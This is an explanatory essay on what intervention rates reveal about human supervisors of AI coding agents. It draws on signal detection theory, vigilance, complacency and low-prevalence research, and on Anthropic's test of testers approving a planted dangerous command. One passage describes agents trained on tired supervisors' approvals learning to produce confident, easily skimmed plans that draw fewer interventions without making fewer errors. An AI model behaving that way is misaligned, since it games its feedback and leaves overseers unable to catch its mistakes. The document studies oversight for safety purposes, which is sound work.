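# What intervention rates say about the supervisor as well as the agent

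## What does an intervention rate record?

An intervention rate is the number of times that people supervising an automated system step in, divided by the number of chances they had to do so. The system may be an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, running commands and editing files, or it may be a self-driving car with a safety driver behind the wheel. Stepping in means stopping the system, correcting it, refusing what it proposes or taking over from it. Companies and researchers often use the rate to score the system, reasoning that a better one needs fewer interventions. Anthropic reported that its own staff's interventions in its coding agent, Claude Code, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

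An intervention rate depends on both what the agent did and what the supervisor did about it. Suppose two people supervise the same agent through the same 1,000 actions. One reads each command before it runs and steps in 125 times. The other is on a video call, looks across now and then, and steps in 39 times. Anyone who treated these counts as scores would conclude that the distracted supervisor had an agent about three times as good, even though the agent was the same. To learn anything about the agent from the rate, one first has to work out how the supervisor affected it.

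### Four ways of supervising

What counts as an intervention, and as a chance to intervene, depends on how people supervise.

Some supervisors approve each step. Before acting, the agent sends a permission prompt asking for a yes or no, and the supervisor intervenes by answering no. Even then, the intervention rate depends on which kind of request is counted. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code refuse only 3% of its permission prompts but 39% of the plans it proposes.

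Other supervisors switch on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking, and then watch and interrupt. New users of Claude Code run about 20% of their sessions entirely on auto-approve, according to Anthropic data cited in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. An uninterrupted action is harder to interpret in these sessions, because the supervisor may have looked at it and found it fine, or may not have seen it.

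A supervisor can also take over the work. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) gives the example of a driver whose car is parking itself. She sees that it will roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree, so she takes control and parks it herself. Safety drivers in test cars also take control, and their employers report these events as disengagements. Taking over demands more of a supervisor than pressing a stop button. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person must understand the situation for control to be transferred safely.

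Finally, people review finished work and then accept it, correct it or send it back. That one verdict covers everything the agent did, possibly hundreds of actions, and the reviewer may never notice a bad action that didn't affect the result.

The chances to intervene differ so much that a rate means little unless the reader knows what it is measured against. Suppose a supervisor interrupts once in every 20 actions. That makes three interventions in a session of 60 actions and six in a session of 120, even though neither the agent nor the supervisor has changed. Anthropic's figures, which fell from 5.4 to 3.3, count interventions per session, so the meaning of the fall depends partly on whether December's sessions had as many actions as August's.

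Developers also oversee an agent before it acts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they monitored agents in real time and reviewed their work afterwards, but also set controls in advance and planned jointly with the agent. A developer who settles the plan first may well prevent bad actions she would otherwise have had to stop. Her intervention count then falls, although the model is the same and she watches it no less closely. An agent's error rate therefore always depends on the tasks and instructions it is given.

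### The four outcomes and the arithmetic

Every action the agent takes is either bad, in the sense that the supervisor should have stopped it, or sound. The supervisor either stops it or lets it through. That gives four outcomes:

| | Supervisor stops it | Supervisor lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Bad action | catch | missed error |
| Sound action | false alarm | sound action goes ahead |

Three rates describe how actions fall into these boxes. The error rate, e, is the share of all actions that are bad. The catch rate, h, is the share of bad actions that the supervisor stops. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound actions that the supervisor stops.

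The intervention rate follows directly. Out of N actions, eN are bad, and the supervisor stops a share h of them, which makes ehN catches. The other (1 − e)N are sound, and the supervisor stops a share f of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

intervention rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

and the errors that get past the supervisor, again as a share of all actions, are

missed errors = e·(1 − h).

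Suppose 100 of the 1,000 actions are bad, and the careful supervisor catches 80 of them but also stops 45 of the 900 sound ones. Then e is 0.10, h is 0.80 and f is 0.05, and the formula gives an intervention rate of 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125. She intervenes 125 times and misses 20 errors. False alarms make up more than a third of her interventions, even though her false-alarm rate is only 5%, because sound actions outnumber bad ones nine to one.

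So even if the supervisor never changes, the intervention count is not proportional to the agent's error rate. Suppose the agent improves until only 25 actions in 1,000 are bad, a quarter of the earlier number, while h and f stay the same. The supervisor now makes 20 catches and about 49 false alarms, so the count falls from 125 to 69, a drop of less than half. With a perfect agent, she would still intervene 50 times. As the agent improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the count.

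The arithmetic also assumes that someone can tell which actions were bad, which can be hard. Another of Herrmann's drivers stops the parking car while a group of small children goes by, then lets it continue. The car may have been about to do something wrong, or she may just have been cautious. In another of his examples, a plant operator ignores an AI warning that a pump needs replacing, because she wants to find out whether the pump will last. She is testing the system and hasn't judged it to be wrong, but a log would still show a rejection. Two reviewers who disagreed about which actions were bad would get different values of e, h and f from the same log.

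### Less able, or less willing

A supervisor who starts catching fewer errors may have become worse at telling bad actions from sound ones, or she may tell them apart as well as ever but have become more reluctant to stop the agent. Psychologists separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book.

Signal detection theory treats the supervisor as someone who forms an impression of how suspicious each action is and stops the action when that impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. Bad actions look more suspicious than sound ones on average, but the two distributions overlap, so wherever she sets the criterion, some bad actions will fall below it and some sound ones above it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which impressions of the harmless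 items average 0, impressions of the items to be detected average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With the criterion at 0.5, the observer responds to 93% of the items she should detect and 31% of the harmless ones. Raising the criterion to 1.5 lowers these rates to 69% and 7%, although she can tell the items apart exactly as well as before.

The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, measures ability. Its usual symbol is d′ (read "d-prime"), and one can calculate it from the two rates, along with a measure of reluctance, c:

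d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ · [z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the supervisor cannot tell bad from sound. A positive c means she leans towards letting things through. Heeger's lecture notes *Signal Detection Theory* illustrate the difference with two equally trained doctors who look at the same scan for a tumour. They have the same information but give different answers, because one fears missing an early cancer and the other fears needless surgery.

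A supervisor's intervention count depends on whether she has become worse at recognising bad actions or more reluctant to interrupt, even if she misses the same number of bad actions either way. The careful supervisor has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. If she is tired, or the code is now beyond her, her catch rate might drop to 40% while she still stops 5% of sound actions. Her d′ would then be about 1.4. With 100 bad actions in 1,000, she would intervene 85 times, making 40 catches and 45 false alarms. If instead her judgement is intact but she has grown reluctant to interrupt, her d′ is still 2.5, and a catch rate of 40% goes with a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%. She would then intervene only 43 times, making 40 catches and 3 false alarms. In both cases 60 bad actions get through, but someone reading the counts as scores would think the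 reluctant supervisor's agent was better, because its count is about half the other's.

Lost ability lowers h relative to f, while lost willingness lowers both. The exact figures, but not the direction of the effect, depend on the assumption that both spreads are normal curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal width in particular is often doubtful.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI. Gaube and colleagues build on that work with a list of what a supervisor needs, most of which fits into the same two categories. She needs to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly; if any of these fails, her d′ falls. She also needs the authority to act and a way to intervene that doesn't take too much time or effort or do too much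 damage to her reputation. Without these, she may see the problem and still let it go.

In these terms, a supervisor who doesn't bother to look will count as less able. The criterion covers only how readily she acts on an impression she already has. If she clicks through prompts without reading them, she has no impression to act on, and any stops she makes are more or less random.

Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the usual cause is a change in response bias, meaning how readily the inspectors call an item faulty. The remedies devised on that basis would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at detecting faults, so it matters which of the two has happened.

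Reluctance need not be a fault, either. A supervisor who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes down should stop an action only when the evidence favours "bad" over "sound" by a ratio of more than

(1 − e)/e × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error).

The first factor is 9 when 100 of 1,000 actions are bad, and 39 when 25 are. If the agent improves this much, a sensible supervisor should demand over four times as much evidence before she steps in, so her catch rate will fall. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports the related result that a general tendency to accept an AI system's advice makes people more accurate when the system is better than they are, and can make them less accurate when it is worse. Since h can be expected to fall when the agent improves, anyone reading the count cannot assume that h stayed constant and credit the whole change to the agent.

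Experiments can measure how much h varies while the agent stays the same. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python programming tasks with a coding agent and planted defects in some of the agent's work. Some were silent defects, where the code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. Beginners found and fixed 16.7% of these, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a more than threefold difference with the same agent is still hard to dismiss.

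The defects themselves mattered even more. Participants fixed 8% of the silent defects on one task and 75% on another. The catch rate therefore depends partly on the agent, or at least on the kind of mistake it makes. If an agent's remaining errors are subtler than its old ones, a supervisor who tries just as hard will intervene less often per error.

The same experiment gives some idea of the stage at which participants missed defects. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test. They examined a risk relevant to the task's requirements in only 40, produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35, and recognised the defect in 30. In most of the misses, participants never saw a sign of trouble, which points to a lack of ability or not looking hard enough more than to a reluctance to act on what they saw. Asking them would not have revealed this,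 because in 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### One count, three possible agents

Suppose the careful supervisor keeps working with the agent for some months, and her interventions fall from 125 to 39 per 1,000 actions. Someone reviews all 39 and finds that 20 were catches and 19 were false alarms. At least three different histories could explain these results.

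| Per 1,000 actions | Bad actions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 80% | 5.0% |
| Later, much better agent | 25 | 20 | 5 | 19 | 80% | 1.9% |
| Later, somewhat better agent | 50 | 20 | 30 | 19 | 40% | 2.0% |
| Later, same agent | 100 | 20 | 80 | 19 | 20% | 2.1% |

If 25 actions were bad, the agent's error rate has fallen to a quarter of what it was, and missed errors have fallen from 20 to 5. People who take a falling count as good news have this case in mind. If 100 were bad, the agent has not improved at all, the supervisor has become the distracted one on the video call, and missed errors have risen from 20 to 80.

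The case with 50 bad actions is the most likely to mislead, because the agent really does make half as many errors. An operator who tested the agent separately would confirm this, and might then trust the falling intervention count. But the supervisor's catch rate also halved, so missed errors rose from 20 to 30 and the resulting work is worse.

The supervisor has also changed in all three histories. Her false-alarm rate has fallen to about 2%, so she has become more reluctant to stop the agent. In the comforting history, with 25 bad actions, she must have improved as well as the agent. She now stops far fewer sound actions and still catches 80% of the bad ones, which means she has become better at telling them apart, with d′ up from 2.5 to 2.9. That could happen if, say, she has got to know the agent's habits. With 50 bad actions her d′ has dropped to 1.8, and with 100 to 1.2.

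The 39 interventions cannot show which of the three histories is true. In each history, 20 of the 39 were justified, so an audit of the interventions returns the same result. The histories differ in the 961 actions that nobody stopped, which contain 5, 30 or 80 bad ones. In the formula, the audit fixes two products, e·h at 0.020 and (1 − e)·f at 0.019. That gives two equations with three unknowns, and every error rate from 2% up to 98.1% solves them with some suitable pair of h and f. Without the audit, the total alone fits an even wider range of histories. For example, a supervisor with the same agent and undiminished judgement who had only grown more reluctant to intervene would also reach 39, with about 37 catches and 2 false alarms, and would let 63 errors through.

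Heeger's notes describe the same mistake made with a different half of the data. A commission in Boston examined 10,000 medical cases and found that doctors had handled 100 of them very badly. Patients had sued in only 20 of those 100, and Ralph Nader and others concluded that patients sue too rarely. But nobody can judge that without knowing how many lawsuits came out of the 9,900 cases that doctors had handled well. If there were thousands, the opposite conclusion, that patients sue too often, would look more plausible. Nader and the others had only the top row of the table, catches and missed errors, whereas an operator with a log of interventions has only the left-hand column.

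The right-hand column can be large. In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers were shown a dangerous command and stopped it 13.6% of the time. An ordinary log would have recorded the rest as approvals. Narrowing down e requires either checking a sample of the actions that went through or measuring the catch rate, h, separately and dividing 0.020 by it.

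## Why do people catch fewer failures when failures become rare?

Dividing the intervention count by the catch rate gives the right number of errors only if the catch rate is up to date. If it has fallen from 80% to 40% since the operator measured it, the agent is making twice as many errors as the calculation gives. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch for rare events, and their work gives good reason to expect the catch rate to fall as an agent improves. Attention drifts during a long, uneventful watch. People also check a machine less once it has proved reliable, overlook things that seldom turn up, and lose skills they no longer practise. These causes often act together, but they respond to different remedies and don't all change the intervention count in the same way.

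### Attention drifts during a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that its radar operators were missing signals on long patrols, and it asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his experiments, published in 1948, people watched a blank clock face for two hours. Its single pointer moved one step every second but occasionally, at irregular intervals, jumped two steps, which the observer had to report. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A telephone message in the middle of the watch restored performance for a while, so the observers could still see the double jumps.

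Researchers still disagree about why performance falls. Some think close monitoring is hard work that drains a limited supply of attention. Others think the task is so dull that observers' minds wander. A third explanation is that observers learn during the session that signals are rare and start to demand more evidence before reporting one, so their criterion, c, rises while their ability, d′, stays the same. Studies have found both this pattern and a fall in d′ itself. Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that d′ falls mainly when events come quickly and observers have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A supervisor who checks a fast stream of commands against instructions she gave an hour ago is in much the same position.

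Peter Hancock objected in 2013 that researchers partly create the vigilance decrement by assigning tedious tasks that nobody would choose. A developer who wants her own program to work has more reason to stay alert than a volunteer watching a clock. But approving an agent's requests a hundred times a day is also tedious, so the objection is only partly reassuring.

How long an observer has to look also matters. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the earlier vigilance experiments, which suggested that people find rare items less often, used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a radiologist's image stays in view until she moves on. Someone watching an agent on auto-approve is more like Mackworth's observers, because a bad action may scroll past while she looks away. A permission prompt stays until she answers it, like the radiologist's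 image. If a supervisor who answers prompts still misses a larger share of errors when they are rare, a passing lapse of attention probably isn't the whole explanation.

### People check steady automation less

Unlike Mackworth's observers, who did all the watching themselves, people who supervise automation share that job with a machine and usually have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reproduced this situation with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people each took part in four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

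For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those with the alternating one. The researchers called this complacency and described their results as the first empirical evidence that it affects performance.

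This experiment established a difference between constant and changing reliability, and the constant group included people whose routine performed poorly throughout. It therefore doesn't prove that reliable machines make careless supervisors, though people often cite it for that. Only later experiments show what happens when failures become rare.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested the extreme case in which the automation failed only once per session. One group did all the flight tasks together, a second did only the monitoring, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. People doing all the tasks were worse at noticing the automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they had manual control. More of them noticed the failure when it occurred in the first 10 minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last 10.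 The group with the simple vigilance task showed the same decline. People who did only the flight monitoring, which was complex enough to occupy them, noticed the failure equally well early and late. Each participant could only notice the one failure or miss it, so a design like this needs many people to give a precise catch rate.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. They varied how reliable the system was and how complex the monitoring, and tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable. This is more direct evidence than the 1993 experiment that improving a machine can lower its supervisor's catch rate.

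The effect depends heavily on what else the supervisor is doing. In experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had only the monitoring task caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. On their account, a complacent supervisor has mostly moved her attention to the manual tasks, which nobody else will do. Whether that is a mistake depends on the machine's reliability and the stakes, and it may be a sensible response to growing trust.

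The multitasking condition is the realistic one for developers supervising coding agents. An agent that works alone for 20 minutes is useful largely because the developer can do something else meanwhile. Laboratory results from people with a single task would therefore overstate how many failures she catches.

Lapses can also occur in more realistic settings. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

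The 1993 experiment suggests varying the automation's reliability as a remedy. Operators wouldn't periodically make an agent worse just to keep its supervisor attentive, but they can plant harmless faults in its work so that the supervisor sees failures more often than the agent produces them. Visual search researchers have tested a version of this.

### People miss rare targets more often

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked at one display after another and said whether each contained a tool. The displays were cluttered with overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a little like X-ray images of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect.

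Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who repeatedly answer "no" give up their searches sooner, eventually stopping before the average time it takes to find a target. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff suspected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these people saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They had 20 adults search 1,400 displays each for a tool among photographs of toys, birds, clothes and food, and varied how often a tool appeared. Half could not change their answers, while the other half could press a key during the next display to reverse the previous answer.

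| Share of displays with a tool | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, no correction possible | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Missed, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Missed, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The people who could correct their answers made about as many errors at first as those who could not, but then reversed most of their misses of the rarest tools. Response times fit this explanation. In the group without corrections, people answered 231 milliseconds faster on the displays leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit. They also slowed down just after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the miss.

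Letting people correct their answers doesn't seem to remove the prevalence effect in every setting. The effect persisted in later experiments that allowed corrections and used realistic X-ray images of luggage. An agent's supervisor has a further difficulty, because the agent may already have deleted the file or sent the message by the time she realises she should have refused.

Fleck and Mitroff's results suggest that people missed more tools when tools were rare entirely because they became less willing to report them, not less able to find them. False alarms fell along with hits. People without the correction key wrongly reported a tool in 0.70% of empty displays when tools were common and in 0.06% when they were rare. Calculated from the group averages, d′, which measures the ability to find tools, is about 3.7 at all three frequencies, while c, which measures reluctance to report them,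 rises from about 0.6 to 1.0 and then 1.4 as tools become rarer. But each false-alarm rate is based on fewer than ten false alarms, so the match between the three values of d′ is partly luck.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, also reports that low prevalence usually lowers both hits and false alarms. This suggests that people set a stricter criterion and also stop searching earlier. It is hard to separate these two changes using the rates alone, because someone who examines only half of each display will find fewer targets and also see fewer harmless objects that she might mistake for targets.

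Eye-tracking helps separate loss of ability from loss of willingness, and it points to some of both. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier eye-tracking work establishing that people often miss rare targets because they never look directly at them. When they do look at one, they are more likely to dismiss it than if targets were common.

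Dewis and colleagues tested how much of the prevalence effect comes from wandering attention. They analysed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls in an online experiment. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and their minds wandered more when targets were rare. The statistical models that best fit the misses included mind wandering but no direct effect of rarity.

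That would make the prevalence effect largely a problem of attention, like the vigilance decrement. But Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably acts both directly and through wandering attention, because the better models often outperformed the others by small margins and a purely attentional explanation would be hard to reconcile with two decades of earlier findings. Their evidence is also partly correlational, since they controlled how often the target appeared but not whose mind wandered. And people had to report their own lapses when asked, which may have drawn their attention back to the task.

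Professionals can also miss more when targets are rare, though the evidence is mixed. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested mammography specialists on the same cancers twice, once in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and once in a set where it was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the other setting. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* cautions that the researchers chose the cases specially, so the 30% does not measure how many cancers the hospital misses overall, but the comparison is still informative because the images were the same. By contrast, Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study from 2003 that found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately readers detected disease. They suggest that radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds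 on an X-ray image, do not start responding "no" rapidly as people do when they see over a thousand displays in a session. If they are right, a supervisor who approves prompts every few seconds is more likely to miss rare failures than one who reviews a finished piece of work.

Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Researchers have filmed people while they searched, made them wait before they could answer, and shown them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. People still missed rare targets more often than common ones. The effect did disappear when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But people then pick an item in every display, including the great majority with no target.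 When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

Planted targets work better. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. In one block they added 50 extra displays with feedback, either together halfway through or scattered among the real ones. With the extra displays, the students found more of the real targets and searched for about a quarter of a second longer before answering "no". False alarms stayed under 2.2%. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets were the only one of seven measures that helped in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, and that they also increased false alarms.

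Planting faults in an agent's work may mainly help a supervisor catch the kinds of fault that are planted. Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters and varied how often each one appeared among the planted targets. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it was planted. Eye-tracking suggested that people's eyes went more readily to items that shared features with the planted letter, while their criterion did not change. A supervisor who often sees planted file deletions may therefore get better at noticing deletions but no better at noticing a leaked password. Planting faults may also be no better than adding a second reviewer, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

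### Skill fades without practice

The experiments above last minutes or hours, and a rest, a telephone call or a run of frequent targets can reverse much of the decline in detection. Operators lose skills more slowly and take longer to regain them. *Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants. After engineers automate a process, the operator still has to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't. Taking over requires skills that people keep only by using them, and the automation now does the work that gave operators practice. Bainbridge also drew on Mackworth's research to argue that even a highly motivated person can watch effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment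 in operator training.

Few studies have measured this loss directly. The one that has attracted the most attention is Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopy. It looked only at examinations the doctors did without the AI. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

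The fall is large, but it could have other explanations because patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period. The detection rate also has the same weakness as an intervention rate, because it depends both on how many patients have adenomas and on how many of those the doctor finds. If the later patients were healthier, the rate would have fallen even with no change in the doctors' skill. Three months is also a short time for people with years of practice to lose a skill, so they may instead have lost a habit of close attention, which should return faster.

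*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor needs to know the work well, keep track of what the agent is doing and question what it proposes. The more she delegates, the fewer chances she has to practise these skills. Someone who starts using an agent as a beginner may never acquire them.

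They add that the problem may also affect the agent. Developers often train agents on human feedback and may treat approval as a sign of success. A tired supervisor approves plans that read smoothly, so training on her approvals will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These are harder to scrutinise, which leads to more undeserved approvals. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as the supervisor approves plans she would have rejected after looking properly. An agent trained this way would draw fewer interventions without making fewer errors.

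This is a position paper, and its evidence is weaker than its thesis. Much of the evidence concerns people who used AI to write or think. One study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Some of the evidence on coding agents is developers' complaints that reviewing is stultifying. These findings make it plausible that long use of an agent lowers a supervisor's catch rate, but to establish that, researchers would have to test the same people on comparable errors before and after months of supervising. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on cognitive degradation in real deployments.

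Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while a long plan unfolds. That is a good reason to think that supervising an agent is harder, but not much of a reason to think that people will get worse at it over time. Practice might well help, as a supervisor learns which mistakes her agent tends to make. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but note that the supervisor needs the same fading skills to judge an explanation, and that a convincing explanation can make her trust a wrong action.

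Their main remedy for fading skill is for supervisors to do the underlying task regularly without AI and to rotate between assisted and unassisted work. The Straits Times notes that airlines already encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally for this reason. A software team that does this gives up some of the speed it adopted the agent for. Supervisors may also resist, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

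### What a falling catch rate does to the count

If the catch rate falls as errors become rarer, catches fall faster than errors. The table shows this using results from Fleck and Mitroff's experiment for people who could not correct their answers. The results are converted to numbers per 1,000 displays, and each report of a tool counts as an intervention.

| Per 1,000 displays | Tools common | Less common | Rare |
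|---|---|---|---|
| Tools present | 500 | 100 | 20 |
| Tools found | 450 | 81 | 13.8 |
| False alarms | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| All reports of a tool | 453.5 | 83.0 | 14.4 |
| Tools missed | 50 | 19 | 6.2 |

From the first column to the last, tools become 25 times rarer, but reports of tools become more than 31 times rarer. Anyone who used the reports to estimate the drop in tools would overstate it by about a quarter. Among the people who could correct their answers, reports became about 26 times rarer, close to the true figure.

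The total number of interventions behaves differently when false alarms are common, as they probably are with coding agents. When 100 of 1,000 actions are bad, the careful supervisor makes 80 catches and 45 false alarms. The agent then improves until only 25 are bad, and her catch rate drops from 80% to 60%. If she has only become more reluctant to step in, with d′ unchanged, her false-alarm rate drops to about 1.3%. She makes 15 catches and about 12 false alarms, so her interventions fall from 125 to 27, a 78% drop compared with 75% for errors. If she has instead lost skill and still stops 5% of sound actions, she makes 15 catches and about 49 false alarms, so her interventions only halve, to 64. Interventions therefore fall faster than errors when rarity makes supervisors more reluctant, as the search experiments mostly suggest it does. A supervisor who has lost skill may keep interrupting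 quite often, with false alarms making up a growing share of her interventions.

In both versions she misses 10 bad actions per 1,000, down from 20, so the work has improved, though by less than the agent has. If the agent's errors fall to a quarter, she would miss more of them than before only if her catch rate dropped below 20%. Changes in prevalence alone seldom lower a catch rate that much. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, targets became 50 times rarer but the miss rate only about quadrupled, so missed targets fell from 35 to 3 per 1,000 displays.

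The reassurance may not extend to the rarest failures. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At these rates, if an item appeared in 1% of 10,000 bags, players would miss it in 8 of the 100 bags that contained it. If it appeared in 0.15% of them, players would miss it in 11 of 15. The comparison is rough because the rare and common items were different objects, and some may have been harder to recognise. But if an agent's supervisor behaves like these players, making a particular kind of bad action seven times rarer might not reduce the number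 she misses.

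## How often do people supervising AI agents catch a bad action?

In the largest test of people supervising a coding agent, only 143 of 1,053 professional testers refused a clearly dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6%. A research vendor hired the testers for a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, and they worked in a coding environment built for it. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with the dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

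With this many people, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also showed the commands to an automated reviewer, which blocked 937. The testers had refused 137 of those, just under 15%, so counting only the commands that the software blocked hardly raises their catch rate. Commands less obviously dangerous than Anthropic says could explain the low catch rate only if the software detects dangers that most testers would miss.

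Tiredness doesn't explain much of it either. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, a drop that resembles the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's observers. But even early on, five testers in six approved the command. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who approve everything at a glance reach 50 prompts sooner than those who read each one, so the late group may have already contained more hasty people.

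A catch rate is more informative alongside a false-alarm rate, but Anthropic doesn't give one for the testers. Users refuse 3% of prompts in ordinary work. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, their d′ was about 0.8, far below the careful supervisor's 2.5. They would still have refused dangerous commands more than four times as often as harmless ones, which would mean at least some of them were reading the prompts.

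### What the approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of prompts but reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic cites as evidence that many users approve prompts by reflex.

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well a supervisor catches bad actions. If 3% of requests were bad, a perfect supervisor would approve 97%, but so would someone who refused 3% at random without reading any. A high approval rate can be correct because many requests are routine. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. These actions include a great deal of routine programming, and Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

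The test result suggests that most refusals in ordinary use have little to do with danger. If users caught 13.6% of bad requests and never refused a sound one, 22% of all requests would have to be bad to produce a 3% refusal rate. Claude Code's requests are unlikely to be clearly dangerous that often. Either users catch a far larger share of bad requests on their own projects than the testers did, or they refuse mostly for other reasons. For example, a developer may turn down a harmless command because she wants the agent to try something else first.

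The approval rate has also risen since March 2026, when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put it at 93%. If the two figures measure the same thing, refusals fell from 7% to 3% in five months. The agent may have improved, its users may have become less careful, or different people may have been answering different prompts. In March, Anthropic offered users a new "auto mode" in which software reviews the agent's actions, and anyone who switched to it stopped answering most prompts. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt.

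The 39% shows that users are willing to push back, but it isn't a catch rate for bad plans, because nobody knows how many of the plans were flawed. Users often reject a plan as part of drafting it. Several of the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* revised the plan repeatedly with the agent before letting it start, because they found it easier to change a design than to change code later. They had good reason to send back a merely adequate plan, while a command of that quality can usually go ahead. Plans are also easier to review than a stream of commands, since they are written in ordinary language and a developer sees far fewer of them.

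### Would people be more careful with their own work?

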